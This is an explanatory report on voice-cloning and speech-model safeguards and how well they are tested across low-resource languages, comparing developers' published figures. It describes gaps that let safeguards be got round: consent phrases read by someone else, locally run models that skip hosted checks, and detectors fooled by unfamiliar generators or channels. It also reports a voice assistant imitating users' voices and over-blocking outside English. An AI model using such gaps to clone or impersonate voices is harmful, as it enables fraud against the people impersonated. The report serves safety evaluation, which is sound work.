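# Testing Voice-Cloning and Speech-Model Safeguards in Low-Resource Languages and Dialects

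## How voices are cloned and which safeguards exist

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate new speech in that person's voice. It is a branch of text-to-speech, software that turns written text into audio in either a preset voice or a cloned one. Studios can use cloning to dub films, and people who have lost the ability to speak can use it to speak in their own voice again. Fraudsters can also use it to impersonate others, so developers add safeguards, which are meant to prevent, block, mark or reveal harmful generated speech.

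Some cloning systems now speak dozens of languages, but the material for testing safeguards is less varied. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) point out that a few well-recorded languages dominate many of the public collections used to train and test synthetic-speech detectors. A detector trained on them may pick up on features of a language instead of signs of synthesis. Language could affect other safeguards for different reasons, or hardly at all, depending largely on whether they work with the words, the speaker's voice, or other properties of the sound.

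### From a short recording to new speech

A current cloning system needs a text and a reference recording of the target speaker, which can be very short. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 openly available cloning models and found that likeness to the speaker rose quickly as the recording grew from a few seconds to roughly 8–12 seconds, after which extra audio added little. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 60 seconds and specifies no retraining for the new speaker. Researchers call this "zero-shot" cloning because the training data contained no speech from the target speaker.

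*Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a typical design. A neural network called a speaker encoder first compresses the recording, whatever its length, into a fixed-size list of numbers, the speaker embedding. A second network takes this embedding and the new text and predicts, one at a time, the small speech units that determine what the voice will pronounce. A third network uses these units and information about the speaker to produce a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Finally, a program called a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave.

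The encoder learns to separate the voice from the words because of how developers pair the training recordings. Wang and colleagues always give the system two different recordings of the same speaker, one as the reference and one as the target that it must reproduce. Because the words differ, the reference helps only through what the two recordings share, which is mostly the voice. The company MiniMax warns in *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) that using the same recording for both roles lets its content leak into the result.

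Some systems take the reference recording along with its transcript and generate new speech as if the same person had gone on talking. This tends to give a closer likeness but requires an accurate transcript, which Wang and colleagues note is often missing for low-resource languages and dialects. Other systems represent the recording as a longer sequence of audio units and need no transcript. As these systems spread, the lack of transcripts will no longer be an obstacle to cloning speakers of those languages.

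The same separation explains how a voice recorded in one language can speak another. According to *MiniMax-Speech*, the embedding holds mainly timbre, the quality that distinguishes one voice from another at the same pitch, and very little of what the person said. The system can therefore combine that timbre with any language it has learned to pronounce. MiniMax used the voices of Chinese speakers to generate speech in seven other languages. Transcription software got between about 1 and 5 words in 100 wrong, depending on the language. When the company also supplied a transcribed sample of the speaker, the likeness improved in all seven languages, but errors rose to between about 2 and 8 words in 100. *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech* (Li, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes how the separation is imperfect, as the accent of the original language often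 carries over with the timbre and may give the clone a foreign accent.

Voice cloning involves two languages, the one the system generates and the one the target speaker is recorded in. The system must be trained on many recordings of the output language, but it needs only seconds of the target speaker's voice, and in principle the language of that sample matters little. Someone whose own language no commercial system supports could therefore still have their voice cloned in English.

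Speech models, like cloning systems, can be a source of risk. They take speech as input and answer in text or speech, as the voice assistants in chatbots do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the first ChatGPT voice feature as a chain of three programs: one transcribed the user, a text model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech system spoke it. The text model in such a chain receives only a transcript, without the speaker's tone or accent. Newer assistants process sound within a single model, which can respond to how somebody speaks but can also produce voices that nobody requested. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports rare cases in testing where the assistant unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering.

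### The safeguards in the order a request meets them

No product needs all of the safeguards below. The ones that apply depend on whether the product clones voices, holds conversations or both. ElevenLabs, which sells cloned and preset voices, describes its safeguards on its *Safety* page as layers, with later ones meant to catch misuse that gets past earlier ones.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it works on |
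|---|---|---|
| Consent check | Before cloning | The words of a set phrase and the speaker's voice |
| Blocked-voice list | Before or during cloning | The speaker's voice |
| Refusal | When the request arrives | The words; in models that take in sound directly, also the voice and other sounds |
| Preset voices with an output voice classifier | During generation | The speaker's voice |
| Content filter | Before and during generation | The words, through a transcript |
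| Watermark | At generation, with a check afterwards | Other properties of the sound: an added signal |
| Detector | After the audio has spread | Other properties of the sound: traces of synthesis |

**Consent check.** OpenAI's instructions for custom voices ask for two recordings, which must come from the same person. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence stating that the voice is theirs and that they consent, and any departure from the script makes the check fail. The other is the sample for cloning. These requirements amount to a test of the words and a test of whether the same person made both recordings. Software commonly does the second test, called speaker verification, by computing an embedding for each recording and measuring how close the two embeddings are.

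A service can check that a speaker reads the right phrase without checking that the voice matches the sample. According to Speechify's *API* notice, the company now rejects a correctly read phrase if the voice does not match. Before that change, an account holder could read the phrase on someone else's behalf. Microsoft adds a human step by requiring customers to apply for access to cloning, and in its template consent statement, speakers give their own name and that of the company that will use the voice. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in March 2025 that some services only asked customers to tick a box confirming they had permission, without checking a spoken phrase or the voice.

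The voice comparison responds to more than the speaker's identity, so the rightful owner of a voice can evidently fail it. On its help page *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, ElevenLabs advises customers to speak in a style similar to the uploaded audio and to avoid background noise.

A blocked-voice list puts some voices off limits, whatever the customer claims about consent. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a safeguard that detects and prevents clones that approximate the voices of listed political figures. Elsewhere, ElevenLabs says the list includes hundreds of candidates, officials and celebrities. The safeguard compares voices, so a false name on the upload should make no difference. But the list can protect only the people the company has added, and private individuals have to rely on the consent check.

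**Refusal** is a safeguard in which the model itself declines a request. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, for example, to refuse requests to identify a person from their voice or judge how intelligent a speaker is. Neither request looks dangerous in writing, because the risk comes from the accompanying recording. The test collection behind Amphion Team's *VoxSafeBench demopage* includes some tasks where the risk is in the words and others where it appears only in the voice or background sound. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other. Refusal also requires a model that interprets requests. A plain text-to-speech system reads out whatever text it receives, unless the operator filters it first.

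The simplest way to stop a voice assistant from impersonating people is to limit it to a few approved voices. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on voices it had created with actors, then added an output voice classifier, a separate program that compares the generated speech with the chosen voice while the assistant is talking and stops the output if the two differ. The classifier doesn't rely on the words being spoken, but its performance may still vary by language, because a voice may sound different in a language that the classifier's developers rarely used. OpenAI also limits the assistant version of GPT-Live, its 2026 voice model, to predefined voices.

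**Content filter.** GPT-4o's filter transcribes what the user and the model say, runs a moderation classifier over both transcripts, and blocks output in certain categories. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation, after which the system can steer the answer, play a spoken warning or end the call. Transcription errors affect any filter that relies on transcripts, so its reliability depends partly on how well the system recognises speech in a given language. Such a filter also can't detect harm that doesn't show in the words, such as a cloned voice saying "I've lost my phone, please ring me on this number."

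A watermark is an inaudible signal in generated audio that software can detect. Google DeepMind says its SynthID tool for music converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, adds the watermark, and converts the result back into sound, and that the watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. OpenAI began adding SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio in July 2026. The watermark is part of the sound, as the marketing trade site PPC Land notes of Google's translated speech, whereas a label in the file's metadata is separate from the sound. A missing watermark is only weak evidence that audio is real, because the audio may come from a generator that doesn't add one.

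A **detector**, also called a "countermeasure" in research papers, judges from the sound of a recording whether it is genuine or synthetic. This is useful to journalists, banks and courts, which often have only a recording of unknown origin. Some detectors have a narrower task. ElevenLabs offers a public classifier that tells users whether a clip came from its own service, but not whether a clip from elsewhere is real.

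Detectors matter more because many cloning models are free to download. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the release of a family of such models. Anyone who runs one on their own computer avoids the hosted services' consent checks, blocked-voice lists and content filters. A watermark helps only if the developer built it into the released software and the user left it in place.

### Counting a safeguard's errors

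Most of these programs give a score rather than a yes or no. In Borodin and colleagues' notation, a high score means that a recording seems genuine, and the detector judges it synthetic if the score falls below a chosen threshold. At any threshold, the detector can miss a fake or raise a false alarm by calling genuine speech synthetic.

A detector might check 100 recordings, 20 synthetic and 80 genuine, and flag 24 as synthetic, 16 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of synthetic recordings it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 16 out of 24, or 67 per cent. The other 8 flags are on genuine recordings, so its false alarm rate, the share of genuine recordings it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent.

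At a slightly higher threshold, the detector flags 17 of the 20 synthetic recordings and 12 of the 80 genuine ones. It therefore misses 15 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the genuine recordings. The error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it reduces a detector's performance to one number without anyone having to decide which mistake is worse.

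Both precision and the equal error rate can mislead in comparisons between languages. Precision depends on the ratio of genuine to fake recordings. If the same detector were tested on 800 genuine recordings instead of 80, with the same 20 fakes, it would raise about 120 false alarms and its precision would fall to 12 per cent, although it would be just as good at telling the two apart. The equal error rate can hide a shift in scores. If all scores, for genuine and synthetic speech alike, are somewhat lower in a second language, a researcher who resets the threshold for that language will still find an equal error rate of 15 per cent, but a bank that keeps its old threshold will catch more fakes and turn away more genuine callers.

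The same terms apply to other safeguards. An output voice classifier gives a false alarm when it cuts off a conversation in which the assistant was using its proper voice. A consent check gives one when it rejects someone who consented.

### Low-resource languages, dialects and accents

A low-resource language has little recorded or written data for training and testing, though researchers do not agree on how little. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers on language and speech technology, found limited consensus on the term. Lack of data was the usual criterion, but papers also cited missing software, a shortage of linguists or native speakers, and exclusion from schools and government. Even a widely spoken language can be called low-resource. One reviewed paper applied the term to Quechua, which millions of people speak.

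Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found 1,073 languages described as low-resource in research papers, with speaker populations from a few hundred to more than a billion. Under one convention they describe, every language is low-resource except the roughly 100 that the main web crawls and translation services support. Their own index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100, and nearly three quarters score below 10. The index draws mainly on written resources, so it is an imperfect guide to speech, because a language may have plenty of text but few usable recordings.

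Borodin and colleagues count a language as low-resource if it has less than 100 hours of Scripted Speech in Common Voice 24.0. By this rule, 45 of the 66 languages in their study are low-resource. Common Voice is a Mozilla project in which volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers check the clips. According to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* announcement, version 24.0, from December 2025, has a total of 38,932 hours in 289 languages. The 100-hour rule is clear and easy to repeat, and Borodin and colleagues adopted it only to standardise their comparisons, but it measures how much volunteers have contributed to one collection. A language with decades of radio archives can fall below the cut-off, and a study that uses another rule may count the same language as well resourced. Findings about "low-resource languages" are therefore comparable only where the cut-offs, or at least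 the lists of languages, are known.

There is also no firm boundary between a language and a dialect. For speech recognition, Mozilla Common Voice suggests asking whether speakers can mostly understand one another if they try. Dialects of a language differ in words, grammar and sound, while accents differ only in pronunciation. If a Canadian and an Indian speaker read the same English sentence aloud, they differ in accent, and a perfect transcript would be identical for both. A dialect speaker may use words that are missing from the transcription software's training data, or that a moderation classifier does not flag as a threat even when the transcript is correct. Testing a range of English accents therefore does not test dialects or other languages.

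## Three views on testing voice safeguards across languages

How much it matters that a safeguard is untested in a language depends on what one expects a test to find. Several developers and detection companies expect safeguards to work about as well in untested languages as in English. Many academic researchers expect them to work worse and want a separate test for each language. Some recent results suggest that failures may depend less on the language than on the software that made the fake and how the audio was recorded and transmitted. Hardly anyone defends one of these views for all voice safeguards. Most people write about only one kind, usually detectors or refusals, and the three general views described here combine their narrower claims.

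### Safeguards largely carry over

Voice comparison, watermarks and detectors all work on sound and don't require understanding the words. A multilingual cloning system uses much the same networks to generate Finnish as English, so those networks should leave much the same traces in the audio. A detector trained to recognize those traces would then not depend on the language being spoken.

The companies that make this case most openly sell detectors, so they have a commercial interest in it. Resemble AI's *DETECT-2B deepfake detection, rebuilt from the ground up*, a product page, explains how a detector might learn such traces. The detector builds on models like Wav2Vec2, which have learned general features of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. Small added modules adapt these models to detect signs of synthesis. The company reports high accuracy even in languages absent from the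 training data, and concludes that the detector is learning "language-agnostic cues of audio manipulation". Resemble AI's Zohaib Ahmed gave a more specific reason to SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, saying that the company trains its newer detector, Detect-3B, to find the mathematical traces that generators leave when they predict one speech unit after another.

Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres, also calls its detector "language agnostic" and says it has tested the underlying models on more than 40 languages. ValidSoft, another vendor, gives a good reason to want a language-agnostic detector, although that reason is not evidence that one exists. It argues that detection has to work in every language because attackers can use any language, and speakers of less common languages and dialects would otherwise go unprotected.

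Resemble AI and Deutsche Telekom have made a more careful argument, based on data protection. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) start from the rule in European law that a system monitoring phone calls may process only the information it needs. A detector should therefore judge acoustic traces alone, and if its accuracy changed with the topic or the speaker, it would evidently be using something else. They checked this with equivalence testing, because an ordinary comparison can miss a difference if it includes too few recordings. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest difference they would tolerate, here 2 percentage points of accuracy, and have to show with high confidence that the true difference is smaller. The detector passed when they compared harmless with fraudulent sentences, men with women, younger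 with older speakers, and people from the eastern United States with people from the western United States. But the study included only native speakers of US English and did not test other languages.

Watermark developers tend not to state the argument. Google puts its SynthID watermark in all audio from a text-to-speech model that supports more than 70 languages. Meshram and Gubin (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, write that this allows "reliable detection" and don't distinguish between languages, presumably because the added signal doesn't depend on the words. There are at least some published figures for voice comparison. OpenAI reported almost identical results for GPT-4o's output voice classifier in English and in all other languages pooled.

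Refusals do depend on words, so they need a different argument. A model that handles text and sound in one network may apply what it learned about harmful written requests to spoken ones. OpenAI checked this for GPT-4o by converting its existing written safety tests to speech and scoring transcripts of the model's answers. It found "high text to audio transference of refusals". For GPT-Live, the company says strong results on artificial spoken prompts indicate that "safety training is transferring", but warns that they may not predict behaviour with real users, whose requests are often more ambiguous and come after longer conversations. GPT-Live can also hand difficult work to the company's other models, and OpenAI says the result then reflects those models' safety training.

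All of this concerns the step from text to speech. For a model to refuse a harmful request in spoken Swahili, its training must also carry over to Swahili from English, or whichever languages dominated that training. The view depends on both steps, but OpenAI's claims cover only the first. The GPT-4o card does mention that moderation may cut off more harmless conversations when they are not in English, though this is not the language difference people usually worry about.

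### Each language needs its own test

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training does not necessarily generalise from English to other languages. They reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2024 on text-based language models and found that about half of the English-only papers did not mention which language was studied. They take this as a sign that researchers assume findings in English hold for all languages.

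They think translating an English test is not enough either, because what counts as harmful varies between cultures. A translated list of English slurs would miss "banana", for example, which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western values.

They also object to averages across languages, because an average can hide that a model is unsafe for speakers of one language. They looked at the harmlessness scores of several older text models in ten languages and found each model's lowest. ChatGPT had the highest average, but PaLM-2's lowest score was higher than ChatGPT's. Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 but scored only 18 in Bengali.

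Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, extend the argument to speech. They found that very few developers of speech models report any safety results outside English, and they say English-only testing leaves "dangerous blind spots". Their test, RedVox, uses requests that volunteers recorded in English and four other large European languages, and the models gave more harmful answers outside English. If safety drops between languages as close as these, it could drop further in languages with much less data, but RedVox can't test this because it includes no low-resource languages.

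RedVox also separates refusals from answers that are harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. A test that only counts harmful answers could make a model look safest in the language it understands worst. Such a model might become more dangerous as its comprehension improved. So a test in a new language has to measure both safety and understanding, which a developer can't infer from results in English.

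*Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes* (2025) points out that languages differ in their words, rhythm, melody and permitted sequences of sounds, so a model trained on one language will probably overfit to it. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) explains that genuine and synthetic recordings both carry the features of their language. A detector trained only on English may therefore learn to classify speech as genuine when it sounds like English and as fake when it contains unfamiliar sounds. The problem is worst in languages very different from those in the training data. The paper proposes removing whatever varies with language from the detector's internal representation, which requires no recordings in the new language. This reduced errors in the experiments, which suggests that language was causing some of them.

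Pretraining on many languages, which Resemble AI relies on, does seem to help. For *SpeechFake* (2025), researchers trained detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages, using only generation methods from the training data. The detectors still did worse in unfamiliar languages, but multilingual pretraining reduced the gap.

Borodin and colleagues try to isolate the effect of language by changing only the language and keeping the detector and text-to-speech program the same. The share of fakes caught still varied widely, so they call language an "independent source of domain shift", meaning a mismatch between the audio a detector learned from and the audio it has to judge. That languages differ does not imply that low-resource languages fare worse, and most of their detectors caught slightly more fakes in those languages than in all 66 languages together.

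At least one detection company, Reality Defender, implies that detectors need deliberate work to cover more languages and accents. The Mozilla Foundation's account of the company's work with Common Voice includes a warning that a detector may label a real voice fake because it doesn't recognise the accent. Reality Defender told Biometric Update that a partnership with ElevenLabs, which supplies synthetic voices for training, had helped it extend detection to more languages and accents. Reality Defender also has a commercial interest here, since it sells the wider coverage.

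### The generator and the recording matter more

A detector can also fail because an unfamiliar system (the generator) produced the fake speech, or because the audio passed through an unfamiliar channel, such as a phone line, heavy compression or a loudspeaker. If these factors cause more failures than language does, a tester who can test only a limited number of conditions should vary the generator, the source of the recordings and the channel first, and add languages later.

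The best evidence comes from *SPADE* (Tseng, Fursule and colleagues, 2026), a study that measured several of these causes. Its fakes were genuine recordings in which software had replaced some of the speech, and the detectors had to find the replaced parts. The researchers trained detectors on English fakes from one generator and tested them on fakes from others. In a second set of experiments, they kept the generator the same but trained on one language and tested on eleven more. Detectors almost always performed poorly on new generators. New languages generally reduced performance less, while added noise reduced it considerably. Tseng and colleagues note that developers keep releasing generators and that nobody can retrain a detector for every one, so this weakness will persist. However, all twelve languages are major ones, and even so, detectors trained on other languages had far more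 trouble with Japanese and Chinese than with the rest.

Processing can also greatly affect how a detector labels a genuine recording. In tests for *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for comparing detectors, one detector labelled most real speech as fake after software enhanced it. Ahmed made a similar complaint about rival products, telling SiliconANGLE that a filter or compression throws most detectors off completely.

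*BabelFake* (2026) presents a collection of fake videos in five European languages. No language was consistently harder across the detectors, and the differences depended on each detector's design and training data. This suggests that the languages are not difficult in themselves. A particular detector can still be weak in one language, however, and *BabelFake* concludes that multilingual testing is important.

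Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AT-ADD*, report on a detection competition with speech in 96 languages. They found only a weak link between how much training data a language had and how well the leading detectors did in it. They name the generator, the source and the recording conditions as "strong confounders", so a language can look difficult because its fakes came from a difficult generator. In the collection that Borodin and colleagues built, for example, all the Danish fakes come from a program called Piper and all the Chechen fakes from one called Silero, so a direct comparison of the two languages can't separate the effect of the language from that of the generator. Their comparisons within a single program avoid that problem, but they used each program's default voice for the language, so the voice may have changed along with the language.

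The case for varying other factors before language is an inference from these results, and none of the researchers draws it. Xie and colleagues write that the language coverage of the training data matters. Their recommendations for future evaluations include labelling acoustic conditions and reporting results by generator. They leave language out of those recommendations, but they do not argue that testers should put it second. Tseng and colleagues want detectors that can handle new languages, new generators and noise. The inference applies only to detectors, because the evidence includes nothing on refusals or consent checks.

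### Where the views part

People who expect safeguards to carry over to other languages treat an untested language as probably fine, while their critics treat it as a risk. A company's statement that it tested 40 languages does not resolve this disagreement unless it gives the results for each one. Even then, a small difference between two languages could be due to chance, and a small sample could hide a real difference. To show that a safeguard is no worse in another language, a developer would need something like Müller and colleagues' equivalence test, comparing languages instead of American regions.

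**Is cloning good enough in these languages to matter?** According to *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes*, a short voice sample is enough to create high-quality speech in any target language. But OpenAI says its own GPT-Live may have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages, IT Brief UK reported in July 2026. Where synthetic speech is poor, listeners may notice without a detector, so testing could perhaps wait. However, a scam caller may not need to sound fluent if the line is bad and the story is urgent, and the clone may be speaking English anyway.

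Each kind of safeguard needs its own tests across languages, because good results for a watermark in 70 languages would not show whether refusals work in any of them. Parts of a single safeguard can also perform differently, since a consent check may compare voices well in a language it transcribes badly. For detectors, the three views predict different results from the same experiment. A researcher could have one cloned voice speak two languages through the same generator and channel, add matching genuine speech, and then repeat the test with the language fixed and the generator or channel changed. Resemble AI's account predicts that changing the language will make little difference. Borodin and colleagues' account predicts a clear difference, and the view that emphasizes generators and recordings predicts a smaller difference than changing the generator or channel would cause.

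**Is "a language" a fine enough unit?** Researchers already divide languages differently. Xie and colleagues merge regional variants into one base language, while Borodin and colleagues list Australian English separately from English. If detectors make more errors on some accents, as Reality Defender fears, a good result for English as a whole may hide failures for some of its speakers. *AUDDT* suggests that a coarser unit might sometimes be enough, because what a detector learned seemed to transfer between closely related languages but not to unrelated ones. In that case, a tester could begin with one or two languages from each family, but would still have to check whether the results hold for related languages.

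## What developers have tested and published

Developers publish much more about how many languages their voice products support than about how well the safeguards work in each one. Outsiders have to rely on product pages and on system cards or model cards, where developers report a model's tests and limits. A company may well run tests it never publishes, so "not reported" means only that a document contains no result.

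### OpenAI's figures for English and everything else

Between March and June 2024, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4o to more than 100 red teamers, outsiders who try to make a model misbehave. They had backgrounds in 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. The first 10 worked with an early model that could handle only single exchanges, while the 65 in the last phase held live conversations through the phone app. OpenAI does not report how many of the 45 languages testers used to attack the voice safeguards. "Multilingual observations" was one topic on a long list that also included self-harm, fraud and copyright. Red teaming is good at finding failures, but it does not give failure rates by language unless testers make comparable attempts in each one.

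For one safeguard, the output voice classifier, OpenAI published separate figures for English and for all other languages combined. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 and 5 in 100 of the classifier's interventions, respectively, were false alarms. Recall was 1.0 in both, meaning no unauthorised voice got through. The test clips included other preset voices, cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and some human recordings. OpenAI counted only "meaningful deviations" from the chosen voice and did not explain what made a deviation meaningful.

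These are good results, and few other voice safeguards have published evidence that they do no worse outside English. But OpenAI did not name the other languages or say how many clips were in each, so the results do not show how well the safeguard works in any particular language.

Such pooling can hide low recall in small languages. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 clips in unauthorised voices, a developer's classifier catches all 950 clips in large languages but only 40 of the 50 in small languages. Pooled recall is 990 out of 1,000, or 0.99, but recall in the small languages is only 0.80.

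OpenAI's recall figure can't mask misses in this way, because if the classifier caught 100 per cent of the unauthorised clips, as the company says, it caught all of them in every language tested. But it is uncertain how many there were. A classifier that catches 10 out of 10 clips in Swahili might still miss a quarter of such clips in the long run, because at that rate it would catch 10 in a row about one time in 20.

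Precision was below 1, so an average could hide low precision in some languages. In a second hypothetical case, the classifier cuts off 1,000 non-English conversations, 900 in large languages and 100 in small ones. If 20 of the 900 and 30 of the 100 are false alarms, the overall precision is 0.95, the same as OpenAI's figure, but precision in the small languages is 0.70. Even a separate precision figure for each language would not tell users how often the classifier cuts off permitted speech in their language, because precision leaves out the conversations it rightly let continue.

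OpenAI warns of excess blocking outside English but gives no rate for it, and describes the resulting disconnections as a matter of product quality and usability. A difference of 0.01 in precision would hardly need such a warning, so the problem may be worse in particular languages or may come partly from the transcript filter.

OpenAI does not break down the card's refusal figures by language. When the company converted its written safety tests to speech, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent in text. It avoided unnecessary refusals in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent in text. These figures support OpenAI's claim about moving from text to speech, but not about moving from English to other languages. The company also used English voice samples to check whether the model behaved differently towards different accents.

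OpenAI examined five African languages separately: Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. It tested them only in text, with questions about reading comprehension, reasoning and common falsehoods. A better score on written questions in Hausa doesn't show whether the voice assistant would refuse a dangerous request from a Hausa speaker, or whether the voice classifier would work during the conversation.

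The card for GPT-Live, published two years later, contains more safety figures, but none by language. OpenAI built one new test from recordings of real users who had agreed to share them, and another from artificial spoken prompts. On the real recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for requests about illicit behaviour, up from 0.74 for the previous voice model. Its score for emotional reliance was lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the artificial prompts, it did at least as well as the previous model in all eight categories and scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour, up from 0.63.

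OpenAI chose cases that its older models handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often the new model fails in ordinary use. They might still be useful for comparing languages. Recordings from ChatGPT users could well include many languages. If they do, OpenAI could sort its existing results by language, at least for languages with enough recordings.

OpenAI describes the red teaming in less detail than it did in 2024. Internal and external testers worked "across languages", but OpenAI does not say how many testers or languages there were. The testers first tried the model without safety training, as a baseline, and then ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. In every round, they tested the model without the checks that the finished product adds around it.

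The topics included impersonation, speaker identification and scams. According to OpenAI, early tests suggested that the model already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so the company focused on other problems, such as sexual content and self-harm. The company gives no impersonation figure for any individual language, nor a pooled figure like the one for GPT-4o.

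OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces a live translator that understands more than 70 languages but speaks only 13. A filter on incoming speech must therefore cover over five times as many languages as a filter on the translation. OpenAI says classifiers monitor these sessions and can halt a harmful conversation, but it does not report how well they work in any language.

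### Google's cards and ElevenLabs' safety pages

Google spreads its safety information over several cards that refer to one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the March card for a voice assistant model, lists six kinds of content that company policy forbids, including hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. It also lists the kinds of evaluation the company carried out: automated tests, assessments by specialist teams, and a review before release. It gives no safety scores, although it includes exact scores for ability, such as 95.9 per cent on a test of spoken reasoning.

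For risks and mitigations, Google refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which Flash Live is based. That card may not help much with speech. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed safety reporting and found evaluations of Gemini 3 with text and images as input, but none with speech. They also found no statement of which languages were tested. A reader who follows Google's references could therefore find no evidence of how the assistant responds to a harmful spoken request, even in English.

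Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a card from August, also mentions red teaming but contains no safety scores. It acknowledges that the translator may have trouble recognising the language when someone has a non-native accent, speaks a language similar to another, or switches rapidly between languages. If the system misidentifies the language, any filter that relies on its transcript may receive the wrong words.

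Google says on Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page that its translator keeps the speaker's natural tone and rhythm across more than 70 languages. It also warns that the translator's voice may change after a long pause, or stay the same when several people are talking quickly. Listeners to a fast conversation could therefore hear one person's words in a voice that resembles another's, even though nobody was trying to impersonate anyone. Google reports no figures on how often this happens or whether it varies by language.

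The same page mentions internal and external safety evaluations and says that all audio from Google's models carries the SynthID watermark, but gives no detection rates. Meshram and Gubin also give none in their announcement of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which lets users control accent as well as language. The more languages and accents a system can produce, the more combinations someone would have to test before calling watermark detection reliable in all of them.

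Google publishes some multilingual safety results for models that answer in text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports a single figure for "Multilingual Safety", a change of 1.84 percentage points from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that safety in non-English languages got slightly worse compared with the previous version, although overall safety was similar. So an update can make a model less safe for people who don't use English while leaving its overall safety almost unchanged. But both results combine several languages, and a change from an earlier model doesn't show how safe either model is.

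Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a speech card newer than the March and August ones. The card, from 24 September 2026, is for Gemini 3.8 Audio and covers live conversation and text-to-speech. Developers on Google's forum refer to a "Voice Replication" feature in the new text-to-speech model. If people can use it to copy a voice, consent checks will matter for Google's products as well as for specialist cloning services.

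Such services have added languages quickly. ElevenLabs lists 29 languages for its Eleven Multilingual v2 model and more than 90 for the Eleven v4 family. According to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections*, published in 2026, the company updates its list of blocked voices as new elections approach. It also uses a check called Voice CAPTCHA, in which customers read a newly generated script aloud and software compares their voice with the uploaded sample. A new script makes it harder to pass the check with an old recording of someone else. However, the customer must be able to read the script, and ElevenLabs does not specify which languages the scripts come in.

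ElevenLabs also moderates content and has begun adding SynthID watermarks. It concedes on its safety page that its safeguards may block legitimate users or miss malicious ones, but it gives no rate for either error in English or any other language.

Some of these tools are already in use in Portuguese. ElevenLabs supplies speech technology to Brazil's electoral court and plans to train partners of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations, to check suspicious recordings with its speech classifier. ElevenLabs describes the partnership without reporting how often the classifier misses ElevenLabs audio in Brazilian Portuguese or how often it wrongly flags real recordings of politicians, which journalists using it during an election would want to know.

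A case study from ElevenLabs also appears on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which collects examples of organisations using its framework for managing AI risks. NIST says it does not validate or endorse the organisations or their approaches, so the listing is no substitute for an outside test of the safeguards.

### How many releases report any languages

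The survey by Savoldi and colleagues shows how common these omissions are. They examined 38 models that take speech as input and can answer open-ended requests, choosing the latest version from each family. They searched each model's card and technical report for eight terms, including "safety", "jailbreak", "fairness" and "red teaming". For 11 of the models, they found a documented safety evaluation that stated which languages it covered. Eight of those evaluations were in English only.

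The other three models, or 8 per cent of all 38, were evaluated in other languages as well as English. The evaluation of SeaLLMs-Audio covered English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and that of Raon Speech covered English and Korean. The evaluation of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal covered the most languages, which were English, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Japanese and Chinese. Microsoft has not released the test data, so other researchers can't run the same test on their own models. The survey records a safety evaluation of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni in English only.

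Altogether, the 11 evaluations covered 12 languages. None included Hindi, Bengali, Arabic or Swahili, all of which have many millions of speakers, let alone the thousands of smaller languages.

The developers of three more models, Google's Gemini 3 and Gemma 4 and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic, described safety evaluations without specifying the languages. Savoldi and colleagues found no documented evaluation for the remaining 24 models. One of these, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, does have safeguards, including the session classifiers described in OpenAI's announcement, so 24 is not a count of unprotected models. The number may also be slightly too high, since a keyword search can miss a test described in other words.

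The survey excluded models built for a single task, including systems that only generate speech, so its figures do not cover voice-cloning services such as ElevenLabs or free cloning models such as Qwen3-TTS. The developers in the survey mostly tested how models respond to harmful requests, so the 8 per cent figure does not cover consent checks or watermarks.

The table below compares Savoldi and colleagues' entries for Microsoft and Alibaba with the companies' own documents. A document that covers several languages may not give a separate result for each.

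| Product and document | Languages | Safeguards named | Safety results by language |
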